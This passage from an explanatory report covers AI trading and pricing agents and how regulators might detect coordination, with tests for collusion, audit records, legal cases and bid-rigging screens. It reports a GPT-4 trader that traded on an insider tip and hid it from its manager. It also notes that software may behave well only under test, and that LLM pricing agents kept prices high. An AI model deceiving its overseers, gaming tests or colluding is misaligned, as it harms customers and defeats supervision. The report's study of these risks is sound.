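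### When the law would treat the funds as a group

US law treats two or more investors as one person if they act as a group to acquire, hold, vote or sell a company's shares. If the ten funds were a group, their combined stake would have passed 5% when each held just over half a percent, and they would have had to file a Schedule 13D disclosing their purpose within five business days.

Courts look for an agreement, though it need not be written and they can infer it from circumstances. In *Hallwood Realty Partners v. Gotham Partners* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that investors who had discussed a company and bought into it were not a group, because the evidence did not establish that they had agreed to act together. Ten managers who never spoke to one another and followed similar advice would have a stronger defence. Investors often buy the same shares without any agreement,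 because they read the same analysts' reports or, in the case of index funds, follow the same rule.

Several changes to the facts could alter the answer:

- If the funds let the model trade without approval, the company that operates it may itself have the power to buy and sell their shares. That company could then have to report all 49%, whether or not the funds form a group.
- If the model told each manager that the other nine were buying, and the managers bought because of it, their chat logs could be evidence of a common plan.
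- If one fund tipped off the others about its own coming 5% filing so that they would buy first, the SEC's 2023 guidance indicates that they might form a group.

The law is less clear about shared advice on voting. Many funds follow proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote at shareholder meetings. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to examine whether investment advisers that coordinate their votes through a proxy adviser form a group. The same question would apply to ten funds that received voting recommendations from one AI model. The funds' 49% matters mostly because of the votes it carries, so their votes may be better evidence of common control than their purchases.

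A regulator could also screen for shared buying without deciding whether it is a group. Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a standard measure of herding in 1992. For one company's shares in one quarter it is

*H* = |*B* / (*B* + *S*) − *p*| − *A*,

where *B* funds bought, *S* funds sold, *p* is the average share of buyers across all companies, and *A* is the gap that chance alone would produce. If ten funds all buy and *p* is one half, the gap is 0.5. Chance would produce about 0.12, so *H* is about 0.38.

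That is a strong result for a single company, but a regulator would screen thousands. Ten funds choosing at random between buying and selling would all buy about once in 1,024 times, so a screen of 4,000 companies with ten active funds each would produce about four such cases by chance. Real funds also respond to the same news, which would produce many more cases. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied the measure to live trading by AI agents.

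### What a firm would need to record

The firms that use the models hold the missing evidence about advice. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record, or "signals", that an auditor could use to trace a trading agent's decisions. The table orders them by how often researchers record them, starting with the most frequent.

| Signal | What it tells a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | Why the agent claims it acted and how sure it claims to be |
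| Time-stamped inputs | What information it used and whether that was available then |
| Model version and configuration | Which model, prompt and settings were running |
| Messages between agents | Which agent passed a belief or task to which |
| Evaluation over time | Whether its confidence and performance held up |
| State and memory | When a belief entered its memory and which decisions used it |
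| Order linked to intent | The purpose and authorisation behind each order |
| Human intervention | Who approved or overrode an order, and why |
| External records | What brokers, exchanges or blockchains recorded |
| Identical-input replay | Whether the agent decides the same way again |

Their invented example shows why one signal is not enough. An agent reads a false headline about the chipmaker NVIDIA and records in its memory that the company's outlook is good. It buys shares two days later and again two days after that. Its explanation mentions an upgrade, and it puts its holding at 3,000 shares. Checking the news feed would show that the headline was false, the memory log would link the headline to both purchases, and the broker's statement would show only 2,800 shares.

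The survey ranks evidence as an auditor would, from weakest to strongest: the agent's own account, internal logs, tests that rerun its decisions, inspection of the model's inner workings, and confirmation from an outside party such as a broker. One experiment it covers supports ranking the agent's account last. Researchers gave GPT-4 the role of a trader, put it under pressure and passed it an inside tip. The model traded on the tip most of the time and usually concealed this from its manager.

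Replaying a decision is also limited as a test for slant. In another test, small models nearly always repeated their decisions but were only 20% to 42% accurate. The most capable models repeated theirs 50% to 96% of the time. If an auditor reran the haulage recommendation and got a different answer, the cause could be a slanted input, a model update or ordinary randomness. Getting the same answer would not show whether the recommendation was slanted, because a model with a hidden preference could repeat it every time.

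No study in the survey recorded all five things that Ren and colleagues consider essential for reconstructing a decision: the inputs, the reasoning, the link from order to purpose, the model version and any human intervention. The best recorded three. One person classified the studies, often from summaries, so the exact counts are provisional. The studies are research papers, and banks may keep better records than researchers do. But no supervisory text in the survey prescribes a format for an agent's records, so each firm probably decides what to keep.

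The main US guidance on financial models does not fill the gap. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise banks, replaced the guidance that had been standard since 2011 with SR 26-2. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. It is also written for banks, so it would not cover most independent investment funds. UK principles already apply to AI models that inform a bank's business decisions, which is wide enough to include advice that a person approves. Similar Canadian guidance takes effect in May 2027. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) confirmed that EU firms remain fully responsible for algorithms they obtain from others.

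Records also have to be kept until somebody asks for them. US brokers must store electronic records so that any change leaves a trace, but Ren and colleagues note that the rule does not settle whether an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning count as records. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but its high-risk list does not include algorithmic trading.

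### Speculators that learn to hold back

In the ten-fund example, a model gives the same advice to many investors. Separate trading programs can also come to act alike by learning from the market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), using a standard economic model in which a few speculators know what a share is worth and other investors do not. Large buy orders push up the price, which reveals some of what the speculators know. They first worked out what rational speculators would do, then replaced them with programs that learn by trial and error.

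The temptation appears in a simplified version of the game, where two speculators know that a $100 share is worth $112 and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1.

| What they do | Shares each buys | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 4,000 and 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 each |
| Hold back together | 3,000 and 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 each |
| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

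Both traders earn more by holding back than by competing, but either could earn still more in a single round by competing while the other holds back. In repeated rounds, the price reveals this cheating. If both then return to competing, the trader that cheated earns $2,000 less per round than if both had held back, so two rounds of punishment cost it more than the $2,250 it gained. When both hold back, the price also stays further from the true value, and their extra profit comes from investors who trade at that worse price.

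Dou and colleagues found that the learning programs sustained profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent" through two mechanisms. The first was the kind of price-triggered punishment just described, which works only when random trading is limited enough for a price change to reveal cheating. The second was a shared flaw in learning. When an aggressive order loses money through bad luck, a program may stop placing such orders and never discover that they are profitable on average. Programs with the same design make the same mistake, so they all avoid aggressive orders without any punishment.

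Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the researchers deny that there was one. He has a point about the law, which usually requires an agreement, but the economic result does not depend on the word. Informed traders always hold back a little to avoid revealing what they know, and the researchers' competitive benchmark already allows for that, so profit above the benchmark needs another explanation.

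It is less certain whether the result applies to language models. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found in separate simulations that Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, coordinated strongly and were prone to behaviour resembling bank runs. Language models were less prone to runs but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways, so a market of language-model traders might coordinate less than the simulated speculators did. Dou and Goldstein have since extended their work to show how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices have risen, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

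Order records would be poor evidence of this restraint. Each speculator placed a legal order for 3,000 shares instead of 4,000, and a supervisor could recognise that the order was reduced only by knowing what the share was worth. If later news revealed that value, supervisors could check whether prices had moved towards it unusually slowly. But prices also adjust slowly when few people are trading or the news is hard to interpret. Experiments on pricing collusion between sellers have a similar problem with their benchmark.

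### How much trading AI agents do now

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system, warned about autonomous trading agents in *Principals and Agents*, a speech that the Bank of England (2026) published on 11 November. These agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. A year earlier, Hall had told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, though herding was a possible danger (Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The two statements are compatible because the speech was about what agents could do.

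Traders themselves expect the change to be slow. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that they think the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will protect their jobs for a while. They have an obvious interest in believing this, but survey results partly support them. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published research in October 2026 on how financial firms use agents, which Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) summarises:

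| Use of AI agents | Share of full-survey respondents |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acting within set restrictions | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | 2% |

The figures cover financial services generally, not just trading, but they suggest that AI advises people far more often than it acts on its own. The traders may be right that agents will not replace them soon, while most of their firms already use AI as the ten funds do. Current algorithm tags would record a person as the decision-maker in those cases.

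### What supervisors run themselves

Supervisors have begun to use AI too, but outsiders know more about their plans than about how well the tools work. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reports that agencies use AI to monitor financial exposures and communications. The article covers ESMA and the National Futures Association, the US derivatives industry's self-regulatory body. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the government regulator for those markets, announced in August 2025 that it would adopt surveillance software from the exchange operator Nasdaq that provides automated alerts and cross-market analysis. The announcement gave neither the software's statistical power nor its false-positive rate, so readers cannot judge from it how many flags would be right.

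Project Logos is a joint project of the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. It puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets. The experimenters know which agents use the same model, so supervisors could learn from the results what shared advice looks like in trading data, though a simulation cannot identify a suspicious fund.

Published tests of AI monitors, which come mainly from researchers, are a reason for caution. In ReguSim, a simulation that Ren and colleagues review, language models watched for trading agents that broke the rules. The models relied heavily on names that revealed each agent's role. When the experimenters removed the names, the models' F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are right, fell by 8 to 18 points. A simpler detector trained on labelled examples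 did better. A supervisor would need confirmed cases of trading on shared advice to train a detector for it. Past manipulation cases would not work, because steady buying on the same advice looks nothing like them.

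## Testing prices for coordination between pricing algorithms

Sellers can keep prices high much as the simulated speculators held back their orders. Each firm expects its rivals to match a price cut, so none of them cuts. This is called tacit collusion, and it keeps prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the firms. Customers pay more, as they would to a cartel, but US law generally allows tacit collusion. Researchers have developed several tests that could detect it and have tried most of them in simulated markets, where they know what the goods cost and what customers would have bought at other prices.

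### How two firms can keep prices high without an agreement

Most experiments on pricing agents use a simulated market that Emilio Calvano and colleagues studied in 2020. Two firms each make a similar product for $1, and every customer buys from one of them or from neither. With 100 potential customers, the first firm sells

*q*₁ = 100*w*₁ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + 1)

units, where *w* = exp(8 − 4 × price) for each firm. A lower price gives a firm a larger *w* and so a larger share of the customers. Three pairs of prices show how the incentives work.

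| Prices | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 47 each | $22 each |
| Both charge $1.92 | 37 each | $34 each |
| One cuts to $1.66, the other stays at $1.92 | 62 and 22 | $41 and $20 |

The competitive price is $1.47, at which neither firm can earn more by changing its own price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge $1.92. At that higher price, each firm earns about 50% more, and the number of customers who buy nothing rises from 6 to 27.

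Retaliation can deter cheating here, as it did for the speculators. A firm that cuts its price from $1.92 to $1.66 gains about $7 in that round. But if its rival then returns to $1.47 and both firms stay at that price, the firm earns about $12 less per round than before the cut.

Researchers summarise such outcomes with a collusion index, which Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, write as

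Δ = (π − π<sub>competitive</sub>) / (π<sub>monopoly</sub> − π<sub>competitive</sub>),

where π is average profit. In this market a profit of $28 gives (28 − 22) / (34 − 22) = 0.5, halfway between competition and monopoly. The index falls below 0 if the firms undercut each other past the competitive price. It is much harder to calculate for real firms, because an outsider has to estimate both benchmarks from uncertain costs and demand.

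### What pricing agents did in experiments

Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs set the two prices. Each program sought only its own profit and could not communicate with the other, yet they learned to keep prices high and to punish price cuts. Tran and Yu (2026) got a similar result in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, where their Q-learners' profits reached 0.86 on the index. Other researchers doubt that the finding is general. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues re-examined the original programs and found too little evidence that they systematically learn to collude, as Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) note in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin showed that seemingly collusive prices can arise when programs explore too few alternatives.

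Q-learning programs also need long training before they price well, which makes them impractical for many firms, whereas language models can start at once. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer therefore put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same market. Garra (2026) describes and partly repeats their study in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. In the original study, each agent saw the market's history for the previous 100 rounds and the notes it had written to itself, but not the demand formula. The researchers ran 21 markets of 300 rounds each with each of two prompts, and measured prices mainly over the last 50 rounds.

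Both prompts asked for long-run profit without mentioning collusion, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to the monopoly level under the prompt that warned agents not to undermine their profitability. They were lower under the other prompt, which said that undercutting a rival can raise sales. The researchers then reset finished simulations and replaced the agents' notes with ones expressing concern about starting a price war. The agents charged more, so the notes seem to influence prices.

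The results were weaker when Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, 29% ended above the competitive price. Garra also tried three remedies. Warning the agents in their instructions reduced the excess but did not remove it. Deducting the damages a court might be expected to award brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third seller with random prices had the strongest effect.

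Competing firms may use different models, goals and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how much these differences affect collusion, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1. The researchers varied an agent's patience by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Agents in the market | Price rise above the competitive level |
|---|---|
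| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
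| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the agents weakened the coordination, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. The price increase was greatest with three agents, so adding firms did not steadily reduce prices. This may be partly because, in Lee and Park's version of the market, a third firm lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.37 and raises the monopoly price from 1.92 to 2.00. The monopoly price is then 46% above the competitive price, instead of 31%.

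Given these results, tacit collusion among all 41 food companies that use Calder's model is unlikely. But a single county's contract may attract only two or three bidders, and they could easily be using the same model.

### Forcing a price cut to see who retaliates

Keppo and colleagues measure prices because high prices harm customers, whatever happens inside the agents. Tran and Yu object that a high price does not show collusion. In their view, a cartel exists only if its members punish a firm that cheats. Agents may also overcharge because they have misread the market, and that problem needs a different remedy.

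Tran and Yu test for coordination by copying a running market, including the agents' notes and every random choice still to come. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for one round, then compare its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the test forces one of them down to 1.63, a 10% cut. If the rival also charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, the cut caused the response. Tran and Yu score this as 1, a full match.

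A firm that cares only about its current profit lowers its own price by 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut, because the rival's lower price changes what it can profitably charge. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response, and also check whether the initial cut lost money for the firm that made it. The test worked on agents known to punish. Q-learners responded with a cut 1.3 times as large as the initial one, and a language model instructed to punish responded with one 1.72 times as large.

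Of nine language-model agents that had received no such instruction, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas an ordinary competitor would have followed 37% of it. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Most of the other agents seemed to follow crude rules. When the researchers multiplied every amount of money by ten, the price index changed for six of seven agents, although changing the currency should not affect a seller that understands its market. GPT-5.2 was the most capable model in these pricing tests, and developers have since released stronger ones, which may punish price cuts more readily.

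The test also casts doubt on earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues had found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, which they took as a sign of reward and punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent they had told to care only about the current round, so it had no reason to punish anyone. What the agents wrote was also unreliable evidence. Open-weight agents mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. Lee and Park similarly concluded from nine models that reading an agent's stated reasoning is not enough to detect collusion, because a model can describe its reasoning accurately and still keep prices above the competitive level.

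Tran and Yu's clearest demonstration used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. They trained some copies against a rival that always repeated their last price, and others against a rival that often undercut them. They then paired each trained agent with itself. Both kinds of pair charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. When one agent was forced to cut its price by 10%, agents trained against the copying rival did not respond, so the cut was profitable. In four of nine training runs, agents trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut and made it unprofitable. An auditor who saw only prices and profits before the cut could not have told the two kinds of pair apart.

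The punishment was weak even in those four runs, since price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. A test that cuts the price for only one round would also miss an agent that retaliates only against long or repeated undercutting. The greatest practical difficulty is that a regulator needs a copy of both the agent and its market. Hartline, Long and Zhang add that software may behave well only under test conditions, as Volkswagen's diesel engines did in emissions tests.

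### Auditing a seller's regret

A regulator can avoid both problems by examining records of real sales. Hartline and colleagues proposed such an audit in 2024, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) improved it in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. The audit measures regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. When both firms charge $1.92, either could earn $7 more by cutting its price to $1.66. When both charge $1.47, neither can gain by changing its price. A seller that keeps ignoring profitable price cuts is either colluding or pricing badly.

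The audit has five steps.

1. **Keep the records.** In each round the seller logs the price it charged, the quantity it sold and the probability with which its algorithm could have chosen each price.
2. **Estimate sales at other prices.** Pricing algorithms vary their prices to learn about demand. If the algorithm charges $1.66 in one round out of 20, the auditor counts the sales in that round 20 times. For a price that the algorithm never tries, the auditor assumes that sales would have equalled those at the nearest lower price in use. This assumption can only count against the seller.
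3. **Calculate the regret.** For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most, and adds up the gains.
4. **Allow for unknown costs.** The auditor repeats the calculation for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest result.
5. **Apply the pass rule.** The seller passes if this lowest regret, plus a margin for statistical error, is no more than 2*r*, where *r* is a tolerance the regulator has set.

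The formula in the third step is

*R*(*c*) = Σ<sub>*p*</sub> max<sub>*q*</sub> (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> π<sub>*t*</sub>(*p*) [(*q* − *c*)*x*<sub>*t*</sub>(*q*) − (*p* − *c*)*x*<sub>*t*</sub>(*p*)],

where *c* is the cost of one unit, *T* is the number of rounds, π<sub>*t*</sub>(*p*) is the probability of charging price *p* in round *t*, and *x*<sub>*t*</sub>(*p*) is the quantity that would sell at that price. The expression in square brackets is the profit at the replacement price *q* minus the profit at *p*.

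Calibrated regret compares a seller's record with what it could have earned by replacing the prices it charged, allowing a different replacement for each price. A simpler measure compares the whole record with a single fixed price. Hartline and colleagues prove that the simpler measure is too lenient, because one seller can steer a rival that uses a common learning method into charging high prices while both sellers still pass the test.

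The audit needs only one seller's records. Unlike a test of residual correlation, it does not require distinguishing innocent from suspicious similarity between sellers.

The audit needs an enormous amount of data. Suppose a seller has ten possible prices of up to $2 and has at least a 5% chance of choosing each one in every round. The researchers' formula then requires more than 2 billion rounds to guarantee with 95% confidence that the audit catches a regret of 7 cents per potential customer. Less data may often be enough, because this is a worst-case guarantee, but Hartline and colleagues recommend the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales. A school-meals supplier that bids a few times a year would produce too little data for it.

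A seller can also fail the test without colluding if its algorithm is bad at pricing. Hartline and colleagues think this matters little, since good algorithms are easy to obtain. Tran and Yu's results suggest it may matter more for language models, several of which overcharged by following crude rules. Such a failure would not be evidence of collusion, but it would still help customers by pushing the seller to replace a tool that overcharges them.

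### What happens when the regulator does not know the costs

The audit's main weakness is that its fourth step gives sellers the benefit of the doubt about their costs. In the example market, a firm with a cost of about $1.53 would charge $1.92 when competing honestly against a similar firm. If the regulator cannot rule out a cost that high, two firms whose true cost is $1 can charge $1.92, their monopoly price, and pass the audit.

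Hartline and colleagues showed that ordinary learning programs can end up in this position. They ran 100 simulations, each a million rounds long, of two Q-learning sellers that learned using their true costs of 0.10 and 0.20. The highest competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55, but the programs usually settled on 0.60 and 0.65. At the first seller's true cost, the audit's estimate of its regret was about 0.012, twice an example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.30, the estimate fell to about 0.003, and the seller would have passed.

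To address this, the researchers propose investigating what a reasonable seller in that market would pay and requiring pricing vendors to log the costs their clients enter. For frozen meals, invoices could provide this evidence. For Calder, though, the audit would still miss the original concern, because if the model persuades the company to buy expensive sensors, the company's costs really are higher and a price that covers them is competitive.

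### Shared pricing tools and the case for them

A company that sells pricing advice to competing firms can coordinate their prices directly. In *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, Harrington (2026) proposes comparing prices with the adoption rate, the share of competing firms that use the tool. His economic model predicts that users' prices rise with adoption if the firms have an unlawful agreement, and that average prices stay the same if they don't. Plaintiffs may be able to run this comparison on public data before a court gives them access to the algorithm.

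A study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, prices rose substantially after both had switched from manual to algorithmic pricing. But firms don't adopt pricing software at random. If landlords tend to buy it in cities where demand is already growing, rents will rise with adoption even if the software has no effect, so a good test has to separate the effect of the software from that of demand.

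Shared tools can also lower prices. A specialist with many clients has more data and more experienced staff than a single hotel or landlord. When demand falls, its algorithm can quickly cut the price of rooms that would otherwise stay empty, while an owner working from habit might take weeks to do so. The algorithm will also raise prices faster when demand is strong, and it can charge more to customers who are willing to pay more, so whether customers gain overall depends on the market. Hartline and colleagues criticise San Francisco's ban on algorithms setting rents because it also excludes tools that would increase competition.

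Harrington accepts that these benefits are real but shows that they can make collusion easier. A firm that leaves the scheme to undercut its rivals also loses a useful tool. The more useful the tool, the larger the markup its vendor can build in before clients leave. He cites a working paper by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim for evidence of apartment rents above the competitive level.

### Where US law draws the line

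Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires an agreement. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Courts have left it alone mainly because matching prices may only mean that firms face the same costs, and because a judge can hardly order a company to ignore how its competitors will react.

Sethi argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that neither reason applies to software. Experts can inspect an algorithm or run it in a simulation, and a court doesn't have to set a firm's prices, because it can order the firm to remove the feature that punishes price cuts. Removing that feature is a plausible remedy for programs like the Q-learners. It would help less with most of the language models that Tran and Yu tested, because those models overcharged without punishing anyone.

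Recent decisions have gone the other way. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that competing hotels' subscriptions to the same price-recommendation service did not establish an agreement. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over Project Nessie, an algorithm that the FTC says predicted when other shops would follow a price rise. The claim survived an early attempt to dismiss it, but the court treated Nessie as a single company's practice. According to Sethi, the FTC can challenge such a practice only under a separate law, and only by showing anticompetitive intent.

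### The RealPage and Agri Stats settlements

The Justice Department has concentrated on firms that share confidential information, which gives it something closer to an agreement. In August 2024 it sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and it later added six property managers to the case. It alleged that competing landlords had agreed to pool data such as lease renewals and occupancy forecasts, and to use software designed to align their rents. RealPage settled on 24 November 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) lists the main terms:

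- When it recommends a rent, the software may generally use only the landlord's own data and public information.
- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Its current models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state.
- Any limits on price increases and decreases must be symmetrical, and each landlord must choose its own.
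- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months.

RealPage paid no financial penalty and admitted no wrongdoing, Real Estate News (2025) reported. In July the Justice Department (2026) filed a proposed judgment against Willow Bridge, one of the landlords, that refers to the RealPage judgment as already entered. A judge had approved the department's settlement with another landlord, Greystar, in March (Fowler, 2026), and in June a judge approved a $7 million settlement between the landlord LivCor and nine states (MLex, 2026). A federal court has also approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in the class actions that renters brought against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026).

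The same issue can arise without a pricing algorithm, as in the Agri Stats case. Agri Stats collects prices, output and costs from meat processors' accounting systems and sends detailed comparisons back to them. The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement on 7 May 2026. If the court approves it, Agri Stats will have to stop issuing sales reports and stop reporting production, cost and labour data for individual companies or plants. It will also have to offer most of its remaining information to buyers such as grocery chains. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the department's Antitrust Division, called it "a significant red flag" when companies share information with close competitors that they consider too sensitive for everyone else.

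In the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026), the group's senior lawyer Lee Hepner called the deal "a slap on the wrist" that leaves Agri Stats in business.

Both settlements restrict the flow of confidential information. The agents in the pricing experiments had no such information and saw only past prices and their own sales. Some still kept prices well above the competitive level, and limits like RealPage's would not have stopped them.

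### New state laws and investigations in Europe

Some US states have gone further than federal law. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence prices. It bars firms from using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or from coercing others into adopting its recommendations. The law also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege at the outset facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

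New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rented housing. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that gathers and analyses information from several landlords. A plaintiff can therefore focus on how the software works and has less need to prove what the landlords said to each other.

EU competition law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so it can apply to looser forms of cooperation. It still allows a firm to adapt independently to its rivals' prices. EU officials are looking for warning signs in pricing algorithms, and the UK's competition regulator is investigating hotels.

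For Calder, the legal outcome would depend largely on where the model got its information. If it advised one caterer using what another had told it in confidence, the case would resemble RealPage's. If it used only published prices, a federal court would probably treat similar bids as lawful parallel conduct. A plaintiff in California could argue that the model was a common pricing algorithm, but would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

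## Screening public contracts and the tools that award them

Public tenders are easier to screen than shop prices because several companies price the same job at the same time, and the authority that opens the bids records each offer. Huber and Imhof (2023), in *Flagging cartel participants with deep learning based on convolutional neural networks*, cite an estimate that ending bid rigging might cut tender prices by 20% or more. Both bidders and buyers can use AI in a tender. Calder's model calculates the company's bid for the school-meals contract, while the county may use a model of its own to draft the specification, score the offers or suggest suppliers.

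### How rigged bids differ from honest ones

In a typical bid-rigging cartel, the members choose which of them will win and at what price. The others submit "cover bids", which only have to be higher. Huber and Imhof studied four such cartels among Swiss road builders in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels* (2019). Rigged bids were closer together than honest ones, and the winning bid was further from the rest.

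The spread screen uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. Bids of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.8, so the coefficient is about 16%. For bids of 100, 103, 104, 105 and 106 it is about 2%.

The gap screen divides the difference between the two lowest bids by the average difference between neighbouring bids. Every step in the first set is 10, so the ratio is 1. In the second set the lowest two bids are 3 apart and the average step is 1.5, so the ratio is 2. These invented bids resemble the Swiss ones:

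| Tender | Coefficient of variation | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bids of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 | 16% | 1.0 |
| Average honest Swiss tender | 8.1% | 1.0 |
| Average rigged Swiss tender | 3.4% | 2.2 |
| Bids of 100, 103, 104, 105 and 106 | 2% | 2.0 |

A third screen tracks which companies win over time. A cartel has to give every member some contracts, or the losers will leave, so its members often take turns winning. Honest companies can seem to take turns too, for example when a builder that has just won a large job has no spare crew and bids high for the next one.

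Kei Kawai, Jun Nakabayashi, Juan Ortner and Sylvain Chassang developed a way to separate the two explanations by comparing companies that barely won with companies that barely lost. They applied it to school-milk tenders in Ohio and municipal contracts in Japan. When honest bids are almost equal, luck largely decides the winner, so narrow winners and narrow losers should have had similar amounts of work beforehand. In a cartel that takes turns, the narrow winner is the company whose turn had come, and it will have won less work recently than the narrow losers. If the cartel instead reserves each contract for the company that already holds it, existing contractors will win more of the close contests than luck would explain.

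The same four economists also noticed that losing bids very close to the winning bid were strangely rare in Japan. An honest bidder that regularly won by a clear margin would raise its price, because it could charge more with little risk of losing. Their tests check whether bids are consistent with competition. The tests are not trained on proven cartels, so they have no accuracy rate to compare with those of machine-learning screens.

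### How often the screens are right

Huber and Imhof combined the spread and gap with other measures, such as the number of bidders, in two machine-learning models. They trained the models on three-quarters of 584 tenders, about half of them rigged, and tested them on the rest. Over 100 random splits, both models classified 84% of tenders correctly. One flagged 86% of rigged tenders and 18% of honest ones, and the other flagged 83% and 15%.

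An authority can reduce false alarms by flagging a tender only when the model's estimated probability of collusion is at least 70%. The false-positive rate then falls to about 10%, but the models miss about 30% of rigged tenders. Huber and Imhof suggest opening an investigation if the screen flags more than half of a market's tenders in a given period. If it flags between 20% and 50%, they suggest first checking whether the flagged tenders involve the same companies, the same region or a rotation of winners.

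The Swiss data were unusually favourable for detection because half the tenders were rigged and every bidder in those tenders belonged to the cartel. If only one tender in 20 were rigged, fewer than a quarter of the second model's flags would be correct. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) explains that bids from honest outsiders distort the statistical signal. For example, adding one honest bid of 90 to the tightly packed set raises its coefficient of variation from 2% to almost 6%.

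One solution is to calculate the screens for small groups of bidders instead of whole tenders. Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, classified 90% of groups correctly in Swiss, Japanese and Italian data. This could also help find the few bidders in a market that share an AI model. But 20 regular bidders form 1,140 groups of three, so if nearly all the groups were innocent, a 10% error rate would produce over 100 false flags.

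The hardest test, in *Public procurement cartels* by Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues, used 73 proven cartels from seven European countries. Many countries do not systematically publish losing bids, so the test could not rely on the spread or gap between bids. It used substitutes such as the number of bids, the use of subcontractors and the number of different authorities a company sold to. The best model was 84% accurate on new contracts from cartels in its training data. Accuracy fell to about 72% on cartels outside that data, compared with 58% for labelling every contract honest.

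The false-positive rate on unseen cartels was 35% to 43%, depending on the method. Fazekas and colleagues also scored 3.3 million contracts from the seven countries. If nearly all of these contracts were honest, the screen would wrongly flag more than a million of them at those rates. An authority could still use the scores to decide which markets to examine first.

### What the screens would show if bidders only shared a model

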